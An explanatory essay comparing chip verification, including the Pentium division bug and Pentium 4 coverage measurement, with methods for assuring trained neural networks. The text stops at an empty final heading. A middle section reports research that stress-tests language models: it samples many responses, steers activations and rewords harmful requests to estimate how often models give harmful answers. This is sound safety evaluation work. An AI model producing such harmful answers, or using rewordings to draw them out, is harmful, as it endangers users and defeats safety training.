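# Lessons from chip verification for assuring trained neural networks

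## How chips are verified, and how a trained network differs

Chip verification checks, mostly before manufacture, that an integrated circuit's design does what its specification requires. It is needed because mistakes in silicon are expensive to correct and because chips have long been too complex for any one engineer to understand. AMD's MI455X, a recent accelerator for AI workloads, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package), according to *The EDA Primer*, a guide to chip-design software (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026).

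Trained neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, pose a similar problem of size: a large one contains billions of numbers, and nobody can predict what the system will do by reading them. Researchers have therefore tried chip engineers' methods on networks: measuring how much a set of tests has covered, proving properties, comparing two versions, and breaking the whole into parts. Chips have much of what these methods need because people design them and keep records along the way. Training fills in most of a network's contents, so which methods carry over depends on how much of what they need is also present in a network.

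### From written specification to silicon

Chip design starts with an architecture specification, a document that states what the finished chip must do. For a processor, it defines which instructions the chip accepts and what each one does to the data. Engineers divide the chip into blocks and write RTL (register-transfer level) code, which looks like a program and describes how data moves and changes in each tick of the chip's clock. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that one large block of an Intel processor has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL code.

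An ordinary program called a synthesis tool then turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates (small circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT) and the wires between them. Other tools place each gate on the silicon and route the wires, producing the layout, a drawing of every shape in every layer of the chip. The team then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the first chips come back three or four months later. At Intel in the late 2000s, more than 500 engineers worked on a new processor design for two to three years, and they usually needed another 9 to 12 months after tape-out to reach a version fit for production.

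Errors can enter at every step, so engineers check each level against the one above it.

| Step | What can go wrong | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to RTL | An engineer misreads the specification or makes a slip in the code | Simulation guided by coverage; formal proof for selected blocks |
| RTL to netlist | The synthesis tool introduces an error | Equivalence checking |
| Netlist to revised netlist | Late changes, such as clock wiring or a bug fix, alter the logic | Equivalence checking again |
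| Netlist to layout | A signal arrives late, a wire joins the wrong points, or the factory cannot make a shape | Timing analysis; comparison of the drawn circuit with the netlist; geometric design rules |
| Layout to silicon | Physical effects appear that the models left out | Tests on the first manufactured chips |

In simulation, engineers run the RTL as a program on test inputs and compare its outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that computes the intended answers. They write some tests by hand, but more often they specify what counts as a legal input and have software generate millions of them at random. Simulation is so slow that Intel's full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor runs at 2.66 billion. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that all the simulation a large server farm performed before tape-out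 was equivalent to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real chip.

Coverage is the share of a chosen list of situations or structures that the tests have reached. Part of the list comes directly from the code: every line executed, every branch taken, every signal switched between 0 and 1. Engineers add the rest from experience, such as a buffer being full when an interrupt arrives. They aim random tests at the scenarios they have thought of and hope the tests also hit most of those they have not. Kaivola and colleagues call this approach very powerful in practice, but say that for any coverage goal, further progress usually becomes extremely hard at some point well below 100%.

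Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. An engineer writes a property, such as "every request receives a response within 16 clock cycles", and a tool either proves that it holds for all inputs and all sequences of states or produces a counterexample. Automatic tools run out of time or memory on wide arithmetic circuits and whole chips, so most companies prove selected properties of selected blocks and simulate the rest.

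Equivalence checking is also a form of proof, but it does not require a statement of what the design should do. It proves that two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist, give the same output for every input. The check therefore passes even when the RTL contains a mistake, as long as the netlist reproduces it.

Engineers want proofs because they cannot test every possible input. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 160 input bits, and therefore 2¹⁶⁰ possible input pairs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A finished 2.66 GHz processor that tried one pair per clock cycle would need about 1.7 × 10³¹ years to test this one instruction, which is more than 10²¹ times the age of the universe. Memory adds to the problem because a chip's response can depend on what it did earlier. *The Trust Problem*, a university course text by Reddi and Tschand, describes a toy processor with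 32 registers of 32 bits and one kilobyte of cache. The registers and cache alone hold 9,216 bits, so the processor has at least 2⁹²¹⁶ possible states.

### The industry's record

Chip companies put a lot of effort into verification, but the results are less impressive than that effort might suggest. Siemens EDA reports that functional verification takes an average of 49% of project time on chips with fixed circuits. It is not unusual for a processor project to employ five verification engineers for every designer.

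The best-known figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, runs with the Wilson Research Group. The company's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects (chips whose circuits are fixed at manufacture) and 284 on FPGAs (chips whose logic the owner can reprogram later). Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, wrote in the blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of the IC/ASIC respondents reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024.

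First-silicon success means that the first version of a chip back from the factory was good enough to go into production. The survey asks how many "spins", or rounds of design and manufacture, a project needed to reach production. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, put the share that needed only one at about 32%. The apparent fall from a third to a twentieth is not a reliable comparison, because the survey changed how it recruited participants. From 2007 to 2022 it used industry lists, including the membership of Siemens's own Verification Academy, and in 2024 it moved to a commercial sample provider. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating figures from before and after the change as measurements of the same population. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*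 (2024) still describes a sample drawn from industry lists, which does not fit this account.

The fall from 14.4% to 5% is better supported because, according to the 2026 account, both surveys recruited in the same way. However, 5% of 320 is 16 people, and the 2026 sample had particularly strong participation from teams building CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Respondents to the 2024 survey also skipped some questions unusually often. Siemens EDA, which organises the survey, writes the questions and analyses the replies, has an interest in the results because it sells verification tools. Wilson Research Group carries out the fieldwork. According to Foster's 2020 and 2024 reports, Siemens EDA kept its account team's customer list out of the sample to limit that bias.

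Foster declines to name a cause, and does not think the data support staff shortages, weak methods, schedule pressure or sheer size alone as the explanation. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that a product can fail when its hardware, firmware and workload first run together, even if every block is correct, coverage is complete and all the proofs are sound. The 2020 survey had also found that design errors were the leading root cause of functional flaws, and that engineers often complained of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications.

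When first silicon fails, engineers usually find the fault in the laboratory and fix it before sale. At tape-out, Intel aimed for a chip that worked well enough to boot an operating system, so that engineers could keep searching for bugs at full speed on real hardware. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* reports ten months from first tape-out to approval for production, then a company record for a new processor design of that family. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to a Synopsys executive cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and the budgets for some chips built for internal use include that cost from the start. The survey still counts a first version that needs changes as a miss, even when the project planned for those changes.

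Bugs missed before manufacture are still expensive. A set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, costs tens of millions of dollars at the leading edge, and a respin adds months. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* warns that a single respin can wipe out a product cycle, though the article ends by promoting the company's tools. Some faults reach buyers, as the Pentium division error did in 1994, and 98% of the FPGA respondents in 2026 reported at least one non-trivial bug that had escaped into production. So the reliability of the chips people buy owes a good deal to laboratory testing and second attempts, as well as to simulation and proof.

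### What a trained network is

A neural network is a very long formula. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, a constant of 0.5, and inputs 1 and 3 computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

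Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs. Engineers design the architecture, which is the number of layers, the width of each and the connections between them. A training program then sets the weights. It starts with random values, runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program stops after many repetitions, and the finished network uses the weights it has reached.

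A trained network, like a chip, has too many possible inputs to test them all. A 28-by-28-pixel grey image with 256 shades can take 2⁶²⁷² forms, and Intel could not test every pair of 80-bit numbers. Chip engineers avoid testing every input by using what they know about the design. Four features of a chip make this possible, and a network has each of them only in part.

### Four features of designed structure

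A test or proof needs an independent specification, meaning a statement of correct behaviour that does not come from the thing being checked. For the Pentium 4, Bentley describes how Intel's engineers compared parts of the RTL with separate specifications written in a formal language. An independent specification can still be incomplete. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities let attackers read protected data from processors that, in the judgement of Reddi and Tschand, worked exactly as designed. Nobody had specified the security property that the design lacked.

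The architecture of a network has a specification in this sense, because mathematics defines what a matrix multiplication or a ReLU must return and an engineer can check the software against that definition. The weights usually have no specification. People train a network to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show one. The training examples are not a substitute, since they give answers for only a finite list of inputs and are hardly independent of the weights, which were fitted to them. Examples held back from training are independent, but they still cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

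People can write a specification for a single hazard. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes the standard form, which pairs a precondition defining a set of inputs with a postcondition on the output. For a network that steers a vehicle, the precondition might cover every situation with an obstacle close ahead, and the postcondition would rule out the action that leads to a collision. A proof of that property is useful, but it doesn't establish how the vehicle drives when the road is clear.

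**Named parts with documented interfaces.** A single-core Intel processor of the 2000s had four main blocks, which Intel calls clusters. One fetched and decoded instructions, another scheduled them, a third carried out the computation and the last handled memory. A team could test the computing cluster alone because Intel had documented what the other three were allowed to send it. Documented interfaces also help chipmakers use ready-made blocks. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the RTL in most large modern chips is new custom work, and much of the rest comes from suppliers who have already verified it. Even in these Intel processors, interfaces were clean and well documented only down to the cluster level, and below that a verifier had to ask the designers.

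A network's layers have names too, and the architecture fixes how many numbers pass from one to the next, but nobody assigned a meaning to each number in this interface. A team testing one layer alone would therefore not know which inputs are legal or which outputs are wrong. Training may still have produced parts with stable functions, but researchers would have to find them by experiment.

**A recorded correspondence between levels.** Each netlist is generated from specific RTL, and engineers keep both. They can check that the two are equivalent after synthesis, after adding the clock wiring and after each late fix, so when a check fails they know which step caused the mismatch. Each level is also a simpler description of the one below it. If an engineer proves something about the RTL, it also holds for the netlist, provided the two are equivalent.

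The software around a network has a chain of this kind, from the code that defines the architecture down to the instructions the hardware executes. A compressed copy of a network can also be compared with the original. But there is no higher level to check the original weights against, because training did not translate them from a more readable description.

Researchers can build a simpler description of a network after training, but they then have to prove that it corresponds to the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the verification proof into two parts. The first shows that a reduced network satisfies the required property. The second shows that the reduced network over-approximates the original, meaning that it allows everything the original can do and perhaps more, so any safety property of the reduced network also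 holds for the original. A chip team already has a candidate for the simpler description before the proof begins, but researchers verifying a network have to construct one. If the reduction is too coarse, it allows so much extra behaviour that the first part of the proof fails.

**Exact, discrete behaviour.** Inside a digital chip, a signal counts as 0 or 1, registers change at each clock tick, and an answer is either right or wrong. Proof tools depend on this because they reason about combinations of yes and no. Engineers have to design for this exactness, since transistors switch gradually and wires delay their signals. They impose timing rules that require data to stay constant for a set interval before and after each tick. The layout checks are partly there to confirm that every signal path obeys these rules.

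A network runs on such chips, so any single run of it operates on bits. But the mathematics of a network uses real numbers, which a computer has to round. The order of the additions affects the rounding, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two machines. Engineers who compare two versions of a network often accept agreement within a tolerance, where a chip engineer would require identical outputs. Success at the task is also a matter of degree. A network that labels 97% of test pictures correctly may count as good, although the same accuracy would be unacceptable in an adder.

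The architecture gives proof tools some help. In exact arithmetic, a network of ReLU neurons is a function made of linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that some input can produce. A tool can examine the pieces one by one if there are few enough, but with 100 neurons there may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

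## The Pentium division error of 1994: what testing missed

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a professor researching prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium computer gave a wrong answer when it divided 1 by 824,633,702,441. He got the same error on three Pentium machines, while older computers gave the right answer. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests that May and had quietly corrected the design. At first it offered replacements only to customers who could convince an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. In December, after weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace every faulty Pentium, which cost the company $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024).

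The Pentium division error is one of the best-documented faults in a commercial chip. Engineers and mathematicians have worked out which part of the circuit was wrong, which numbers trigger the error and how often it occurs, so the case shows in detail how a mistake can get past testing.

### How the Pentium divides

The Pentium uses a version of the long division taught in school. At each step it picks a digit of the quotient, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and scales up the result for the next step. Intel's earlier 486 chip worked in binary and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. For the Pentium, Intel chose the SRT method in base 4, which yields two bits per step. The method is named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the 1950s.

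The hard part of long division is choosing the digit. SRT makes this easier by allowing five digits, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where ordinary base 4 has only four. As Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, each step looks up a digit and then does one line of arithmetic:

next remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

The quotient is the first digit, plus a quarter of the second, plus a sixteenth of the third, and so on.

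The extra digit often makes two choices equally good. When dividing 1.5 by 1, for example, the first digit can be 2 or 1. If it is 2, the next remainder is 4 × (1.5 − 2) = −2, the second digit is −2, and the quotient is 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. If it is 1, the next remainder is 4 × (1.5 − 1) = 2, the second digit is 2, and the quotient is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. The second digit corrects a first digit that is slightly too high or too low.

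A first digit of 0 would make this division give the wrong answer, because the later digits can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3, which is less than the 1.5 needed. With the current digit included, the digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/3 = 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed 8/3 times the divisor. Just under that limit, the only valid digit is 2. If the chip uses 0 instead, it subtracts nothing and multiplies the remainder by 4, which makes the next remainder almost 32/3 times the divisor. Edelman stresses that the calculation can never recover from this, despite the popular belief that SRT corrects its own mistakes.

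The Pentium looks up each digit of a quotient in a table of 2,048 (2¹¹) cells, using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to select the cell. These rough values are enough because the ranges for neighbouring digits overlap. Only 1,066 of the cells are in use, according to Halfhill (1995), in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug*. The rest correspond to remainders beyond the 8/3 limit, which should never occur, and Intel's engineers filled them with 0. Five cells that divisions could reach also held 0 instead of the correct value, 2.

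### A copying mistake or a mathematical one

Intel said that its engineers had calculated the table correctly, but a script for copying it into the chip's circuit had left out a few entries. Halfhill gave the same account in BYTE magazine and added that nobody had checked the circuit against the table. Shirriff came to a different conclusion after examining the silicon under a microscope and reconstructing the whole table from the pattern of transistors. He found 16 missing entries, five of which cause the error. The other 11 have no effect because no division reaches them.

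A misplaced boundary in the table could explain the missing cells. To save time, the Pentium stores the remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries not yet added to it. It adds only their leading bits when it selects a cell, so it may select one that is one cell, or 1/8, too low. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some boundaries by 1/8 and leave others alone, including the top one. The zeros in the faulty table begin where they would if someone had lowered the top boundary too. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, first published in 1995, Pratt (2005) had already suspected this from the chip's wrong answers.

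A faulty copying script would be unlikely to drop exactly the cells along a misplaced boundary, so Shirriff's explanation fits the evidence better. He suspects that the "script" in Intel's statement was the program that calculated the table, which would make the statement technically true but misleading.

The two explanations call for different checks. If a script had dropped entries, engineers could have found the error by comparing the circuit with the intended table. The Pentium had a built-in test circuit that ran through the table and computed a checksum of its contents, but Shirriff points out that this could not catch the division error, because the table held the intended values and those values were wrong. Finding such a mistake requires an independent specification, such as the mathematical definition of division.

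### How many random tests it takes

Divisions hardly ever reach the five bad cells out of 2,048. If they visited all the cells equally often, errors would be frequent. Edelman gives a new proof of a result by Coe and Tang that a division can go wrong only if the divisor has ones in all of its fifth to tenth binary places. A division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below, and no earlier than the ninth step. With random inputs, about one division in 9 billion goes wrong, and the error is usually small. In one of the worst cases, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the Pentium returns 1.3337 instead of 1.3338.

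A short calculation gives the number of random tests needed to find a fault this rare. Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, if n random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n.

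For the Pentium, the rule gives 27 billion divisions. Pratt estimates that the chip could do 9 billion in 75 minutes, so an engineer with a finished Pentium and a reliable source of correct answers could expect to find the error in about four hours. The same test was impractical before manufacture, when the design had to be simulated. Each division takes 34 clock cycles, and Intel's full-chip simulation of the later Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second. At that speed, 27 billion divisions would take roughly 10,000 years.

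The one-in-9-billion figure also assumes that every pair of numbers is equally likely. Pratt measured error rates for other kinds of input, and by the rule of three, those rates require very different amounts of testing.

| Numbers divided | Error rate | Tests for a 95% chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 in 9 billion | 27 billion |
| Results of random arithmetic that starts from the number 1 | about 1 in 4 million | about 12 million |
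| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by one millionth | about 1 in 400 | about 1,200 |

Pratt called numbers of the last kind "bruised" integers, since small rounding errors can turn 5 into 4.999999. Shirriff considers them contrived, and argues that people who start with slightly wrong numbers can't care much about the last few digits of the answer. The disagreement mattered commercially in 1994. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which stopped selling its Pentium computers, said once in 24 days. Halfhill traced the gap to their assumptions. Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day and IBM 4.2 million, which accounts for a factor of 4,200. The remaining factor of roughly 100 comes from IBM's assumption that dangerous pairs occur more often than they would by chance.

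### Parts that engineers believe are unreachable

Besides running random inputs, engineers try to test every part of the design. Pratt argues that the Pentium error exposes a serious weakness in this approach. Engineers leave parts that they believe no input can reach off the list of what to test. If they are wrong about one of them, nobody writes a test for it, and the tests can cover the whole list and still miss the fault. Random tests have some chance of reaching it. This fits Shirriff's explanation better than Intel's, because a misplaced boundary would have put the five cells among those that the designers thought no division could reach. The same problem affects any coverage measure whose list depends on the designers' beliefs.

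Pratt's other lesson is that proofs checked by hand are unreliable but reassure people enough that a machine-checked proof seems to add little. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, recalled a similar problem, in which engineers had shrunk the table and testers had trusted a faulty proof that this was safe. Shirriff doubts this account, in which the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, because the 486 had no such table.

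Knowledge of the design can also make testing far more efficient. Edelman describes a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that chooses numbers close to the boundaries in the table, where mistakes are most likely. Intel's repair filled all the unused cells with 2. This left no wrong zeros in the table, so it no longer mattered which unused cells a division could reach, and the simpler pattern made the circuit about a third smaller. Intel turned to machine-checked proof for the arithmetic of later processors.

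### Rare failures of language models

The rule of three assumes nothing about how the tested object works, so it applies equally to a neural network. But the number of tests it requires is discouraging for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about 2,500 times a day. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once a day on average, a tester would need 7.5 billion responses without one, which is three days of ChatGPT's entire traffic.

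Small tests can therefore be much too reassuring. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When they took one response to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

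Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for failures to occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input would make a small model of one, two or four layers output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish text or Python code. They ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution through each model to get nearly true probabilities. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so few that plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

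One of Wu and Hilton's methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects for this by weighting the results. If an input that produces the rare output is 1,000 times more common in the new distribution than in the original, it counts as only 1/1,000 of a hit. They found a suitable distribution using gradients, which show how much changing each input token would raise the rare output's score.

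Activation extrapolation uses only ordinary inputs and does not search for a failing one. It records the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) just before the final output and estimates how often they would stray far enough to produce the target. The main version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 runs supply about 4.3 billion artificial examples.

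Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, but the extrapolation method also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for failing inputs can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

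*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports a different ranking on the same models and data. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

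Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by reaching it through a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion could, for example, be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. Their estimates were less biased than those of the older extrapolation method, but varied more. The older method scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, because it erred towards overestimates. Parulekar and Liu say that their method is "not a formal safety-certification method", and they have not tested it on models with more than four layers. Some of the activations it explores may not correspond to any real text.

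For larger models, researchers have mostly estimated how often random responses to a single fixed request are harmful. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then sample responses from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. Estimates from 1,000 responses mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. For probabilities around one in 10,000, they needed only 500 responses, whereas by the rule of three it would take 30,000 just to see one failure. Direct counts from 10,000 responses cannot confirm much smaller probabilities, so the lowest estimates depend on the method alone. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) offer a more general framework in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, and tried it on the readability of text from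 a small story-writing model.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered. They start many responses at once, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished responses by internal signs of where they are heading. They copy responses from the rare, promising groups, drop some from the common ones, and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. A response that stands for 1% of the probability might become ten copies of 0.1% each. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses at the end. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, although a poor grouping makes single runs less reliable.

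Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely a model is to produce an unwanted behaviour on the worst of many future requests. For each request in a small test set, they estimate the probability that the model responds with that behaviour. They take the ten highest values, fit a straight line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to a larger number of requests. In one experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 requests for information about dangerous substances to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

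None of these methods requires anyone to know what a part of the network is for. Kahan could aim his tests at the boundaries of the Pentium's table because he knew how the division method worked. Gradients and activations give some of the same guidance for a network, and researchers can compute them if they have its weights. The methods do need a definition of the failure. Angell and colleagues use another language model to judge whether text is harmful, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

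### When someone chooses the input

Each estimate holds only for the distribution or single request it was made for. If no input is more than R times as common in real use as in the test distribution, the real failure rate is at most R times the estimated one. This limit is useful if usage changes only a little. But an attacker can send the same failing input every time. R is then at least one divided by that input's probability in the test distribution, and the limit is worthless. On a faulty Pentium, one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, but 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 goes wrong every time. The Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker thought the public outcry was so strong because customers could reproduce the error so easily.

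Rewording a request can enormously change the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer, even without an attacker. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they leave out adversaries who adapt to the model's replies.

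Wu and Hilton suggest using a test distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least a small probability. The estimation method would then have to distinguish one failing input from none. If every pair of 80-bit numbers is equally likely, one bad pair has a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁰, and by the rule of three a random search for it would take three times as many tests as there are pairs. An estimation method can do better only if the gradients or activations on other inputs show some sign of the failure.

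## Coverage measurement on the Pentium 4

Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000, six years after Nicely noticed the division error. The chip had 42 million transistors, and its design had more than a million lines of RTL code. Intel's engineers decided in advance which situations mattered and measured how many of them the tests produced. Bentley, who managed the testing before manufacture, published the results in unusual detail.

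### Steering random tests

Most of Intel's tests of the chip's inner workings were biased random tests. Software generated them at random, but engineers set the odds so that interesting events came up more often than by chance. Such tests produce combinations that nobody would think to write by hand. But engineers can't know what a random test has exercised without checking, and thousands of tests can repeat the same easy situations and never reach the difficult ones.

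To measure coverage, engineers study the design and list the situations that the tests ought to produce. For each one, they write a monitor, which is code that records whether the situation occurred during simulation. They run a batch of random tests, see which situations are still missing, work out why, and adjust the probabilities used to generate the next batch.

Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation had used the same loop on an earlier processor, the Alpha 21164. *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?* (Kantrowitz and Noack, 1996) describes how they measured the time the simulated system took to acknowledge the processor's commands. Of about 1,570 acknowledgements, none came after one clock cycle and two came after two, while every longer delay was common. The engineers changed the settings to produce one-cycle acknowledgements as well. They report that they usually found more bugs when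 they made tests reach events that earlier tests had missed.

Intel used coverage, along with the number of cycles simulated and bugs found, to help judge when the Pentium 4 was ready for tape-out. A falling bug count alone can mean either that the design is nearly free of bugs or that the tests have stopped reaching anything new.

### Code coverage and functional coverage

Code coverage measures how many of the lines, branches and signals that software lists automatically from the RTL have been exercised by tests. It is easy to measure, and a line that no test has executed is certainly untested. But Kantrowitz and Noack used signal switching only to find large neglected areas, because a signal can switch without the test properly exercising the logic around it.

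For functional coverage, engineers write a list of situations the design has to handle. The two measures differ most when a bug depends on a combination of conditions. The Alpha's cache, a small fast memory on the chip, held copies of blocks of main memory. A valid block could be "shared", meaning another processor might also hold a copy, or "dirty", meaning the chip had changed its copy without yet updating main memory. Kantrowitz and Noack paired each possible state of a block with each command the cache could receive, and counted how often the tests produced each combination. Three of their seven commands are enough to show the method.

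| Command | Not valid | Valid | Valid and shared | Valid and dirty | Valid, shared and dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Over 100 | Over 100 | Cannot occur | Over 100 | Cannot occur |
| Invalidate | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Set shared | Over 100 | Over 100 | 4 | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

Three commands and five states make 15 combinations, of which 10 are legal. Suppose each command and each state has its own lines of code. Five tests could then execute every line: a read of an invalid block, a read of a dirty block, a "set shared" command to a plain valid block, and an "invalidate" command to each of the two kinds of shared block. Code coverage would be 100%, but functional coverage would be only 50%, because the tests exercise 5 of the 10 legal combinations.

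The 4 in the table led the engineers to a design bug. Four times during testing, the cache received a command to share a block that was already shared, which should never have happened. Counting supposedly impossible combinations partly answers Pratt's criticism that engineers leave such cases off their lists. However, a monitor can record only what some test has triggered, and random tests would hardly ever have triggered the Pentium's division error.

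The number of combinations grows quickly, so engineers have to choose which ones to cover. A hundred conditions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. On the Alpha, Kantrowitz and Noack aimed to cover each trap (an event that interrupts normal execution) alone and each pair of traps, but not every group of three.

### What the tests reached and found

By tape-out, Intel was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions inside single units of the Pentium 4, and its tests had hit nearly 90% of them. It was also tracking more than 250,000 conditions that involved several units, and its tests had hit 75% of those. The tests had therefore missed roughly 250,000 single-unit conditions and more than 60,000 multi-unit conditions.

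Intel went ahead with manufacture anyway. In a longer account in the *Intel Technology Journal*, Intel (2001) explains that the engineers first made sure the missed conditions were scattered across the design, then told the team that would test the first real chips where they were. The distribution matters because, as Gluska (2003) points out in *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias*, 80% coverage can be satisfactory or unacceptable depending on what is missing. Banias was a laptop processor that Intel verified soon after the Pentium 4. Some of the gaps in its coverage turned out to be situations that could never occur.

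The Pentium 4 simulations ran on several thousand computers and added up to 2.384 × 10¹¹ clock cycles. A 1 GHz processor would run that many cycles in 238 seconds, or about four minutes, though Bentley gives the figure as about two minutes.

Engineers tested the whole chip and also each of its six clusters separately. They surrounded each cluster with code that imitated its neighbours, so they could produce a particular event directly. This was hard on the whole chip, because the processor breaks instructions into smaller steps and reorders them. Without such control, engineers may know that their tests have missed a situation but be unable to produce it.

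| How engineers found the bug | Bugs before tape-out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one cluster | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal proof, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 | 6% |
| Total | 7,855 | 100% |

These figures do not separate the bugs that coverage feedback helped to find from those that random tests would have found anyway. Gluska did separate them for Banias, where coverage work took about 12% of the verification staff's effort. Only 19 of the 360 bugs found in the last six months before tape-out came directly from studying coverage gaps, and 17 of those were in one especially complex unit. But the team had started measuring coverage only after random tests had removed most of the easy bugs. Gluska judges that at least 10 of the 19 would probably have escaped without the coverage work. The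 gaps also exposed faults in the test software of almost every cluster.

### The untested microcode

Intel's biggest surprise from measuring coverage came in the Pentium 4's microcode, the built-in programs that carry out complicated instructions as a series of simpler steps. Intel had written more than 12,000 new tests to explore everything the processor's instructions were supposed to do, but engineers found that these tests followed fewer than 10% of the possible paths through the microcode.

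Many of the missing paths dealt with page faults and similar events. A page fault happens when a program asks for data that is not in main memory, so the processor has to stop and call the operating system. The test writers had arranged the memory to avoid page faults, because handling one takes many clock cycles and the simulated chip ran at only about three cycles per second.

This was a sensible way to save time, but nobody had noticed how much it left untested. The gap was not visible in the number of tests, and it would not have shown up in their results either, because a test cannot reveal a bug in logic it does not exercise. The engineers changed the tests to cause page faults and found several bugs in logic that no test had reached.

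### Errors that proof found

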